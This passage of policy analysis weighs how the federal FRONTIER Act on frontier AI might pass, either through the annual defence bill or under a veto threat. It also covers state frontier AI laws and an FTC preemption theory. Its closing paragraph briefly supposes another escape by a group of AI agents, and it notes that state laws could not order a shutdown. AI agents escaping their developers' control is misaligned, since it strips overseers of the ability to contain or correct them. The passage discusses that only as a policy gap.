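Supporters could instead add the FRONTIER Act, or part of it, to the annual defence bill. In November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip export limits to the fiscal 2027 version. Trahan's rewrite was unfinished, so the defence bill that Congress takes up in 2027 is a more realistic target.

Congress doesn't accept every proposal for a must-pass bill. In 2025 it left both the preemption of state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act on chip sales out of the defence bill. The negotiators want large majorities from both parties, so they tend to drop clauses that threaten the rest of the bill. The leaders of the Armed Services committees could exclude the FRONTIER Act for this reason. The chairs of the House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees could also object to another committee legislating on a subject they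 oversee.

Putting AI rules in a defence bill would make a veto harder for Trump, because he would also have to reject military pay and weapons programmes. He could still veto it, as he did the defence bill in December 2020, partly because that bill did not repeal legal protections for internet platforms. Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term. Most Republicans wanted that bill for reasons unrelated to technology, which suggests that AI rules in a popular defence bill could become law despite his objections.

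The Energy and Commerce chair's consent would matter most, since it would remove the easiest excuse for leaving the bill out. Supporters might still have to accept a smaller version. Negotiators would probably drop audits first, since they are harder to defend as a military matter than incident reporting and the emergency power, which have an obvious connection to national security.

### No federal law while states act

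Congress will most likely leave frontier AI to the states in 2027, because that is what happens if its members can't agree on a law. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, according to Saxena. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia, who defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary, plans to reintroduce his bill.

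Governors and legislative leaders can stop new laws in their own states. The Trump administration can't cancel state laws by executive order, but it has tried a legal theory for overriding them without Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement declaring that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

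A court ruling would matter more than any politician's change of mind. If judges accepted a broad version of the commission's theory, companies could escape some state rules without agreeing to federal audits, so they would have less reason to bargain with Trahan. If judges rejected it, only Congress could give companies a single standard. A ruling on Colorado's law wouldn't necessarily determine whether frontier laws survive, because they regulate a different risk.

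Among politicians, a Republican governor would make the biggest difference. If Utah enacted Fiefia's bill despite White House opposition, Republican senators would have a model from their own party, and companies could no longer expect strict rules only from Democratic states.

If another group of AI agents escaped in 2027, state officials might receive a prompt report, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would not let them order the developer to shut the model down. Enacting similar laws in more states would not give officials that power.
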